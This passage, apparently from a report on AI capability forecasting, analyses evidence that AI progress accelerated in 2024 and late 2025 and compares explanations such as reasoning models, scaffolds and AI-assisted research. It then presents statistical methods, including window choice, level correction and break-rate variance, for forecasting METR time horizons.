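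METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on data outsiders normally lack. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, AECI covers about 300 models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

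METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which is sensible because the choice of method changes the estimate so much.

Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady growth could explain the results for the public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that adding the newest of them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit quite well.

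Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 13 released reasoning models that set a record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. In a rough check, separate lines fitted to their scores before and after October 2025 rise by 12.7 and 17.3 points a year, a ratio of 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers. But Chow's F is only 1.8, below the 5% threshold of 4.26 for a known break date, so the scores are also compatible with steady growth of 14 points a year.

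Anthropic's record-setting models in the table give a similar result. They gained 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.5 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. With only five models in the later group, the difference between the two rates is about 1.5 standard errors, so the case for a second break rests mostly on Anthropic's internal data.

### What each explanation predicts

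The proposed causes would leave different patterns across developers, tests and dates.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models and reinforcement learning | Each developer's series breaks when that developer adopts the training, and models without it show no break |
| More computation at run time | A jump that disappears when the model answers without reasoning, and a steeper slope only while budgets keep growing |
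| Better scaffolds | Breaks on tests with tools and none on tests without them |
| Tests close to what developers train for | Breaks in coding and mathematics, with smaller ones or none elsewhere |
| Scale artefact | A break at the same level of ability for every developer, whatever the date |
| AI systems speeding up AI research | A break that appears first where developers use the strongest models internally, followed by further acceleration |

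Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, reinforcement learning could produce a real gain that is largest on the kinds of tasks developers train for.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Scores jumped at more than one developer with the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's best score rose from 129.1 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini five weeks later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points above the company's best model of four months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, which was less than a month older. These jumps are similar in size and follow each developer's adoption of reasoning, as the explanation predicts.

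The change in slope is less clear-cut. After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each was fairly steady before and after. On this reading, OpenAI sped up first and set the records for a while, then Anthropic sped up and caught up, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arriving a year late.

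The timing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates this account. Anthropic already had reasoning models in February 2025, but its best score rose by only 8.6 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If reinforcement learning explains the later acceleration, its scale or quality must have increased greatly. The slow months also help explain why estimates of the break's size differ. Anthropic's later growth is about twice as fast as in those months, but METR's longer baseline also includes the jump at Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

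Another problem is that Epoch AI estimates the 2024 break happened in April, with an interval ending in August, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. Part of the gap comes from the method. In the September 2026 data, the trend lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024 and, if extended backwards, meet in about February 2024. A fit that requires the two lines to join would therefore tend to place the bend before September, even if nothing had changed until then.

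But models without reasoning also appear to have sped up. Epoch AI puts their trend at 6 points a year, but their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been so far above the trend that the slow year was a return to it, though its score is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Otherwise, something besides reasoning was already speeding up progress, perhaps better data or more reinforcement learning in non-reasoning models.

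### Computation at run time

Reasoning takes extra computation. The clearest way to isolate its effect is to run the same model with and without it. The five Claude models in Epoch AI's earlier release gained 1.6 to 4.4 ECI points from reasoning. Alibaba published separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B in July 2025, which scored 144.8 and 139.0. The 5.7-point gap also reflects differences in training.

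These gains are about as large as the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two trend lines when reasoning models appeared, so run-time computation could account for much of the jump. But a one-off increase in computation could not speed up progress for the next two years.

Growing computation budgets could speed up the frontier's growth, and OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer, show some sign of this. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and the gap was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Pro versions set most of the records between October 2025 and April 2026, so the widening gap would have added about 5 points a year to the frontier's growth over that period. This figure is rough because the individual scores have margins of two or three points, but it is large enough to explain the whole difference between 12.7 and 17.3 points a year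 in the public data.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

### Scaffolds and the tests without tools

If scaffolds had caused the 2024 break, tests that a model answers in plain text should not show it. But the mathematics index, which includes school and competition problems that need no browser, command line or long run of actions, accelerated along with the ECI and METR's horizons. METR also found no clear gain from Claude Code or Codex over its simpler scaffolds. TasteVal kept the coding system fixed and still found a break in late 2025.

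Only WeirdML V2 fits the scaffold explanation, since it allows no tools and shows no acceleration. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a test could miss an acceleration. Suppose a series on a scale like the ECI's has five models in that year and ten in the next 18 months, with a scatter of 3 points around the trend. If growth rose from 6 to 14 points a year, a test for a break at the known date would detect the change in slope only about 40% of the time.

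The validation method weakens the comparison further. Epoch AI's earliest fit for WeirdML V2 already used data up to January 2025, so a jump in September 2024 would have been in the data used for fitting, not in the later scores used to test the curves' predictions. Even if a test with more statistical power confirmed steady growth on WeirdML V2, the lack of tools would be only one possible reason. Epoch AI suggests another, which is that developers have not trained their models for a setting with so few attempts.

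Scaffolds therefore look like a minor cause of the 2024 break. They may have contributed more to some scores since then. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the choice of scaffold changed results by tens of points.

### Tests close to what developers train for

The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

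METR's update of November 2026 found weaker results on tasks that need judgment, but a low score doesn't show slow growth. A proper test of this explanation would need a series of judgment tasks that began well before 2024, and none of the series analysed here meets that requirement. Lorica notes the same limit in the Anthropic assessment, where much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

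Differences between developers give some support to the idea that an index's mix of tasks affects the gains it shows. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software with 167. An index with more coding tasks would therefore give more weight to Anthropic's recent gains. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Mythos stood out more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's because Anthropic's version contains more coding and long tasks with tools, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics.

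The choice of tests could also explain why METR's ratio is lower for all developers (1.4) than for Anthropic (1.9). Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores suggest, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make 1.9 the more accurate figure.

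### A fault in the scale

ECI points may not be equal steps of progress, so a jump in scores could be an artefact of the scale. This can be checked by comparing developers that reach the same level at different times, because a stretched section of the scale would make them all jump. For the 2024 jump, the comparison is evidence against an artefact. OpenAI's best score rose from 129 to 137 in five weeks, while the record for models without reasoning covered almost the same range between May 2024 and February 2025, at a fairly even 11 points a year.

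Score level is harder to rule out as an explanation for the acceleration of late 2025, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were both near 150 at the time. Developers that reached 150 later also sped up later. Moonshot's best score rose by about 11 points a year from Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, which scored 151. Its best score then rose 6.3 points in three months, a rate of 27 a year. DeepSeek gained under 8 points a year from its R1 model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 149 in April 2026. It then gained 5.9 points in less than four months.

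A scale artefact would produce this pattern. The pattern would also appear if Moonshot and DeepSeek adopted the leaders' training methods a few months late, or if AI help with research spread to them. Each comparison depends on a handful of models. Still, a forecaster should not treat faster growth above 150 on the ECI as proof of faster progress without a second measure.

METR's time horizons show a break in 2024. The flat stretch of METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes, which frontier models were crossing at the time, probably did not cause the break, because METR's published values hardly reflect that stretch. However, METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 made the series bend more, so the size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction.

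### AI systems speeding up AI research

METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers this share very uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

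Cotra works out how much help researchers would need. Let c be the yearly growth in ability from more training compute and m the growth from better methods. If AI help doubles total progress while c stays the same, methods must improve x times as fast:

c + xm = 2(c + m), so x = 2 + c/m

If c is between half of m and all of it, x is between 2.5 and 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up discovery two to three times, the wider range she uses, would then take four to nine times as much labour. She puts the figure today at perhaps ten times, because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

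The agreement between ten and twelve makes the explanation plausible but only weakly confirms it. The staff figure is self-reported, and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it is a consistency check rather than a test of the explanation.

nostalgebraist's objection is that OpenAI's growth also roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. If one doubling came from a change in training, a similar doubling a year later may have the same cause. METR's view can accommodate part of this, since AI help could sustain an acceleration that reinforcement learning started. The two accounts differ in what they predict next. A change in training could settle into a steady new slope, whereas help from ever better models should make the slope keep rising. The year of data since October 2025 is too short and noisy to tell these apart.

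### Two S-curves and a predicted plateau

A rival reading from February 2026 accepts that reasoning models changed the trend but predicts that the gain will run out. It treats ability as the sum of a base component and a reasoning component, each of which follows an S-curve. In general form, with t as the release date again,

y = A/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₁))) + B/(1 + e^(−m(t − t₂)))

A and B are the ceilings of the two components, t₁ and t₂ are the dates when each grows fastest, and k and m set how steeply the components rise. When the second component starts to climb, the total speeds up and looks like a series with a break. Once both components flatten, the total levels off near A + B. A straight line fitted to data from the climb would then overshoot badly.

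The ceiling is hard to estimate. Well before t₂, the reasoning term is approximately Be^(−mt₂)e^(mt), and doubling B while moving t₂ later by (log 2)/m leaves that expression unchanged. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later about equally well. Until growth has visibly slowed, the forecast of a plateau comes mainly from the assumed shape of the curve.

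Measurements since then show no such slowing. The record-setting reasoning models on the ECI improved faster after October 2025 than before it. Progress paused in the summer of 2026, and Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5 was still the record in mid-August. Epoch AI's trend had reached 164.5 by then, which put the record near the lower edge of the trend's 90% prediction interval. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, when the trend was between 165 and 166. Lee's figures come from a later version of the index, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scores about a point higher than before, so Astra's comparable score may be nearer 165, still close to the trend.

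METR's measurements are consistent with this, although the rise from 12 hours to a working week during 2026 was measured across two task suites. Newsroom America describes the November results as continued exponential growth for some abilities. The base component doesn't appear to have flattened when expected either, since models without reasoning gained 11 points in the year to February 2025.

These results contradict a plateau in 2026 but not a later one. Supporters of the two-curve model could add a third component, such as larger-scale reinforcement learning or AI help with research. The model would then fit the new data, but each added component would raise its ceiling, and past data can't show how many more will come.

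## Extrapolating after a break and allowing for breaks to come

A forecaster who accepts that a series has broken still has to choose which past AI models to include in the fit. The forecast should also allow for future breaks.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that fitting some data from before a break along with the data after it often gives better forecasts than fitting only the data after it. A forecast's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Old data increase the bias but usually reduce the variance, so keeping some of them can lower the total. It is best to keep more when the break is small, when few observations follow it, or when the scatter grew at the break.

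Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, give an exact formula for a random walk whose drift changes once. Applied to a capability series, this means that models come out at regular intervals, each adds an average amount of growth plus a permanent random shock, and the average changes at the break. The forecaster predicts the next step as the mean of the last v steps, of which v₁ are from before the break:

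expected squared error = σ²(1 + k²(v₁/v)² + 1/v)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shocks and k is the change in average growth divided by σ. The 1 is the next shock, which no forecast can anticipate. The term with k is the squared bias, and 1/v is the error from estimating an average with only v steps. If v₂ steps follow the break, setting the derivative to zero gives the best share of old data, v₁/v = 1/(2k²v₂). If this share is one or more, the forecaster should keep all the old data.

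Suppose models come out every two months, σ is 0.3 doublings, and four steps have passed since the break. The table shows the typical error, in doublings, of a forecast one year ahead.

| Old steps kept | Doubling time fell from 6 months to 4 | Doubling time fell from 6 months to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 1.86 |

Keeping all the old data hardly affects forecast accuracy after the moderate break, but it makes forecasts much worse after the large one. A forecaster who doesn't know the size of the break should therefore favour recent data.

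The formula assumes that the date and size of the break are known. Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated series of 100 to 200 observations in which the forecaster had to estimate both. Calculating the best window from those estimates generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated date. Capability series usually have far fewer points, so there is little reason to fine-tune the window.

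### Four remedies and the breaks they suit

Using only post-break data makes sense when the slope has changed a lot and several models have come out since the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a minimum window of two to three observations per estimated parameter, which means four to six models for a straight line. With fewer, the forecast interval is very wide. If three models came out six months apart, with a scatter of 0.3 doublings, a forecast two years past the last one would have a 95% interval extending a factor of 4.6 in each direction, even if the forecaster knew the scatter exactly.

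Down-weighting keeps all the models but gives older ones less influence, for example by halving a model's weight for each year of age. It needs no break date, and it suits a pace that changes gradually. Pesaran and Pick warn that its accuracy depends heavily on how fast the weights fall, which the forecaster has to choose.

Another approach that needs no break date is to fit the same line over several windows and average the forecasts. This too favours recent data, because recent models appear in every window and old ones in only a few. Pesaran and Pick compared averaging with a single fit to all the data in series of 100 observations. Averaging raised the squared error by about 1% of the shock variance when there was no break, and cut it by roughly 20% to 40% of that variance when the drift changed by one standard deviation of the shocks. Averaging also did better than estimating the break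 date and dropping the earlier data, except when the change was that large.

The fourth remedy corrects the level. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, analyse the common practice in economics of adding a forecasting model's latest error to all its later forecasts. If a series has jumped by c, the latest error is c plus some scatter, so adding it removes the bias at every horizon but also carries that scatter into every forecast. For a straight line with independent scatter of variance σ², the error variance doubles to 2σ². Averaging the last r errors instead reduces it to σ²(1 + 1/r). The correction is worth making if c is larger than σ/√r. With a scatter of 0.3 doublings, this means correcting for jumps above 0.3 doublings when there has been one AI model since the break, and above 0.15 when there have been four.

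Clements and Hendry tried this on British wages after the relationships in their model had shifted. Three years ahead, the uncorrected forecasts were about 9% too high on average. Adding the latest error reduced this bias to 3% but more than tripled the spread of the errors, so the typical error rose from about 10% to 13%. Adding the average of the last four errors instead lowered the typical error to 9%. Both corrections improved the forecasts one year ahead.

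Adding today's error to a forecast corrects its level but not its slope. If the slope rose by d some time ago, the corrected line will be too low again by dH after a further time H. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, use the pattern of errors to tell when a correction should become a new slope. A run of errors with the same sign and increasing size suggests that the trend has changed. They first correct the level, then replace the corrections with a new trend, which their simulations suggest is feasible after two or three periods. In a capability series, errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 doublings would fit a slope change, and three errors of 0.3 would fit a level shift. But with a scatter of 0.3, chance could easily make one pattern look like the other.

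The two invented series from the start of the report, which both ended at 512 minutes, show how much the wrong remedy can distort a two-year forecast. For the fourfold level shift, extending the old six-month doubling time from the last reading gives the correct 137 hours. Starting from the same reading but using the slope of a single line fitted to all six points gives 568 hours. For the slope change, fitting only the AI models released after the break gives the correct 2,185 hours, while keeping the old slope and correcting the level gives 137 hours.

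| Remedy | Level shift | Slope change | Change of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data only | Unbiased, but discards good evidence about the slope | Best if the change is large and at least four models follow it | Needed if no overlap models exist |
| Down-weighting | The jump inflates the slope until the old models lose their weight | Suits a gradual change | Splice first |
| Averaging over windows | Windows that include the jump give slopes that are too steep | Suits a moderate change at an uncertain date | Splice first |
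| Level correction | Best, with a slope that excludes the jump | Removes only today's error | Works if the new tasks shift all readings equally and the target is the new figure |

After a change of measure, the forecaster should splice the two versions on the overlap models before trying any of these remedies.

### One year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Its three doubling times, from the revision of that month, give very different forecasts for November 2026:

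h = 320 minutes × 2^(365/doubling time in days)

| Models used for the slope | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Forecast for November 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon (one working month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.12 | 93 hours | February 2027 |

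Uncertainty about the starting level also affects the forecast, more than uncertainty about the doubling time does. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which widens the middle forecast to a range of 20 to 84 hours. The interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of only 26 to 57 hours. If the forecast is meant to describe real ability rather than METR's published figure, errors in the human completion times add more uncertainty. An error of a factor of 2.3, the largest ErnestScribbler considered, would move the middle date for month-long tasks by about five months.

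The other remedies can be tried on a small scale with the seven record-setting models that have a horizon on the new suite in METR's January release: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR fitted its own trends to more models.

| Treatment | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, from March 2023 | 131 days | 33 hours |
| Last six, from November 2023 | 104 days | 74 hours |
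| Last five, from May 2024 | 90 days | 124 hours |
| Last four, from February 2025 | 120 days | 49 hours |
| All seven, weights halving with each year of age | 119 days | 48 hours |
| Average of the four windows, on the log scale | not applicable | 62 hours |
| All seven, with the level corrected by the latest error | 131 days | 37 hours |

The level correction raises the line through all seven models by 0.17 doublings to meet Opus 4.5, so the forecast is the same as starting from 320 minutes. Forecasts from single windows range from 33 to 124 hours. The highest comes from the window that starts with GPT-4o, just before the rise from 5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60. If that rise was partly a one-off gain from reasoning, fitting this window treats a level shift as lasting growth. Fitting only the last four models avoids this problem and gives 49 hours, but the 95% interval runs from 3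 to about 720 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next estimates in November 2026, on a changed task suite. Faisal reports a working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. That is close to the middle forecast of 37 hours, but Astra came out in September, only about ten months after Opus 4.5. The three doubling times give about 16, 27 and 58 hours for that date, so 40 is roughly midway between the two higher forecasts.

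Without models measured on both suites, we can't distinguish between those two. If the new suite gives horizons 1.5 times as long as the old one, Astra's old-suite equivalent would be 27 hours, which matches the 131-day trend. If it gives horizons two-thirds as long, the equivalent would be 60 hours, close to the 89-day trend. An effect of this size is plausible, since the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The 197-day trend fits only if the new suite gives horizons about two and a half times as long as the old one.

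### How Cotra's forecast changed in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. On 5 March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

One reason was the 12-hour reading for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast for its release date was 7.9 hours, so the reading was 0.6 doublings above the forecast. Raising later forecasts by this full gap would increase a year-end forecast by about half. But the reading's wide confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, and METR's estimate without the public tasks was slightly below the forecast.

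A partial correction is safer. The forecaster can multiply the latest error by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of real, lasting departures from the trend and N is the variance of the measurement error. If the standard deviation is 0.4 doublings for real departures and 0.9 for measurement error, the factor is about 0.16, and the year-end forecast rises by only 7%.

Cotra's other evidence was that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. AI systems had also completed some very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

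Cotra also questioned whether the unit would keep its meaning. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces. If AI systems could split projects themselves, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for projects of almost any size, and the measured horizon could grow much faster than the underlying skill. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task. Her colleague Tom proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need, which would be another change of measure.

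The estimate of about 40 hours in November is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below her March guess. The new suite contains tasks that are more open-ended than the software work she had in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence that her revision went too far. It suggests the January range was reasonable, though she considered it outdated within weeks.

### Forecasting a number that may be redefined

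In late 2025, a member of METR's staff informally polled colleagues about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, twelve respondents gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. These estimates were conditional on METR still reporting something like its current measure. The average probability that the question would be answerable was only around 60%, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

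Multiplying the averages gives about a 41% chance of an official figure above 16 hours and a 17% chance of one above 32. A published forecast should include both the conditional and unconditional probabilities, because they measure different things.

The condition can also distort the forecast, because fast progress makes a suite more likely to saturate. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and METR can still report a horizon in 40% of the fast cases and 80% of the slow ones. The chance of a usable figure is 60%, as in the poll, but if a figure appears, the chance that progress was fast falls to one third. A forecast that assumes the measure survives will therefore tend to be lower than a forecast of what AI systems can do.

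METR did publish a horizon in November, and at about 40 hours it was above both thresholds. Whether it answers the poll's question depends on whether a suite with longer, more open-ended tasks counts as analogous. Better wording would settle this beforehand by specifying:

- the suite version and the version of the analysis code, since METR's correction in March 2026 changed its figures without any new runs
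- whether the question is about the point estimate or a bound of the interval
- a release deadline for models and a later date for reading the result, since METR took eight weeks to add GPT-5.2 to its list
- what happens if the evaluator replaces the suite or if models reach its limit

For example, a question could ask for the highest 50% time horizon that METR lists by 1 March 2028 for any model publicly released by the end of 2027. The horizon would be the point estimate on the November 2026 suite. If METR has replaced that suite, the judge converts the new figure using the models with the closest horizons among those measured on both suites. If the best model exceeds the range that METR considers reliable, the judge records the answer as "above the limit" instead of voiding the question. This last rule would have mattered in May 2026, when METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

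A forecaster can also forecast whatever headline figure METR publishes on that date, without converting it. The difference between the two forecasts is the change the forecaster expects from revisions to the measure itself.

### Breaks during the forecast period

The window methods above assume that no new break occurs before the forecast date. That is unlikely to hold for AI over several years. A simple way to relax the assumption is to suppose that breaks arrive randomly and independently at a rate of λ per year, and that each changes the slope by a random amount D with mean zero and variance s².

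Let H be the number of years ahead. A break at time u affects the slope for the remaining H − u years, so it moves the final value by D(H − u). In a short interval du, the chance of a break is λdu, so the interval adds λs²(H − u)²du to the variance. Different intervals are independent, so their contributions add up:

added variance = λs² ∫₀ᴴ (H − u)² du = λs²H³/3

The forecast variance from breaks grows with the cube of the horizon H, so breaks add little variance over a few months but are the largest source of it over a few years. Doubling the horizon multiplies their variance by eight. The variance from an error in the estimated slope grows only with H², and an error in the starting level adds the same amount at every horizon.

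Suppose there is one break every two years (λ = 0.5) and s is 1.5 doublings a year. This s is a moderate assumption, since with growth of 2.8 doublings a year, a 40% acceleration is a change of 1.1 and a doubled pace is a change of 2.8. After one year, breaks add a variance of 0.5 × 2.25/3 = 0.375, or a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. After three years, the standard deviation is 3.2 doublings, a factor of about nine.

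The table applies this to the 131-day trend from Opus 4.5. The narrower ranges include uncertainty in the starting level and slope, taken from METR's intervals and treated as independent and roughly normal. The wider ranges also allow for future breaks.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 80% range without new breaks | 80% range with new breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 hours | 21–63 hours | 17–80 hours |
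| 2 | 255 hours | 126–516 hours | 47–1,390 hours |
| 3 | 1,770 hours | 710–4,400 hours | 91–34,000 hours |

Cotra's January range runs from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. The one-year range calculated with breaks has a standard deviation of 0.86 doublings, so her judgment allowed for about as much uncertainty as this calculation.

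The normal approximation is crude at short horizons. With λ at 0.5, there is a 61% chance of no break in the first year, so the true distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails. Repeated negative changes could also make the slope negative, although a record can't fall. A simulation avoids both problems if it draws break dates at random and multiplies the slope by a random factor at each break.

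*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) develops this idea more fully. It treats the parameters of each period between breaks as draws from a common distribution. The sizes of past breaks and the lengths of past periods provide evidence about that distribution, and the forecast averages over the remaining uncertainty about it. For US Treasury bill rates, this method gave better forecasts than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons, as the H³ term would suggest.

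Their assumption that each new slope is a fresh draw implies that a very fast period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In the formula, changes in slope accumulate, so the slope can drift ever further from its past values. The difference is small for the next year or two, but over a decade the formula's intervals would become too wide to be useful.

### Where the break rate could come from

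Counting past breaks is the most direct way to estimate λ. The ECI data start in December 2021, and researchers have proposed accelerations in 2024 and late 2025. Two breaks in about five years give a rate of 0.4 a year. But if breaks arrive at random, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.05 to 1.4. If s is 1.5, breaks could therefore add a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.9 doublings after two years.

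The number of breaks is uncertain, because tests on short series miss small breaks and the public evidence for the second acceleration is weak. Adding other capability series helps less than it seems to. If reasoning models sped up the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the three accelerations count as one event.

Two events barely constrain the break rate λ, so the formula can make a guess look precise. Leaving out future breaks is also a guess, because it sets λ to zero, and it is harder to defend for a series that seems to have broken already. A forecaster can choose a range of rates, state it and average over it. When the changes average zero, the added variance depends only on the average rate, so uncertainty around that average makes the tails longer without changing the variance.

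Extrapolating from early 2025 provides a rough check. METR's long-run doubling time was then 212 days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes. Extending that trend by nine months, to the release of Opus 4.5, gives a forecast of 144 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite, about twice the forecast. The forecast was too low by about 2.2 standard deviations if it includes only uncertainty about the starting level and slope, and by about 1.6 if it also includes breaks with the example's λ and s. A single miss can't calibrate the method, but it suggests that intervals are too narrow when they don't allow for future breaks.

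The assumption that changes average zero may also be wrong. Both proposed breaks were accelerations, and METR expects AI help with research to matter more as models improve. If the average change is m, the central forecast rises by λmH²/2, and s² + m² replaces s² in the variance formula. With λ at 0.5 and m at one doubling a year, the central forecast two years ahead would double. Limits on computing power or practice tasks would be reasons to use a negative m.

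The rate of measurement changes is better documented. METR replaced its suite in January and again in November 2026, so it made two revisions in the 20 months after it introduced the series, or 1.2 a year. The January revision typically moved the horizons of the five 2025 models measured on both suites by 0.35 doublings. A uniform shift has the same effect on the final value whenever it happens, so these revisions add a variance of 1.2 × 0.35² × H to a forecast H years ahead. After two years, that is a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. Forecasts of METR's headline figure should include this uncertainty, but forecasts of ability on a fixed suite should not.

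### What to publish with a forecast

Readers can check or update a forecast only if they know the version and date of every input. The forecaster should also list the models in the fit and explain why the window starts where it does.

The overlap results should appear for each model, with intervals, as they do in METR's January release, which also links to the data. But the release gives no intervals for the new doubling times it reports for the trends since 2019 and since 2024.

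Nguyen and Fithian also recommend publishing two diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. One plots how long each task takes humans against its estimated difficulty for AI systems. The other shows how the chance of success at each task length changes from one model to the next. Together they show whether the forecast passes through a range where a longer horizon means little extra ability, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

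The forecast should show each treatment separately. For November 2026, it would list the results of 19, 37 and 93 hours, the average over windows, and the ranges with and without new breaks. A forecaster who also wants a single number should publish the weights. For example, weights of 10% on the slowest trend, 60% on the middle one and 30% on the fastest, averaged on the log scale, give 46 hours. A reader who thinks the 2024 acceleration was a one-off can lower the weight on the fastest trend and recalculate. After the suite is revised, anyone with the new overlap results can convert all of these forecasts and score them.
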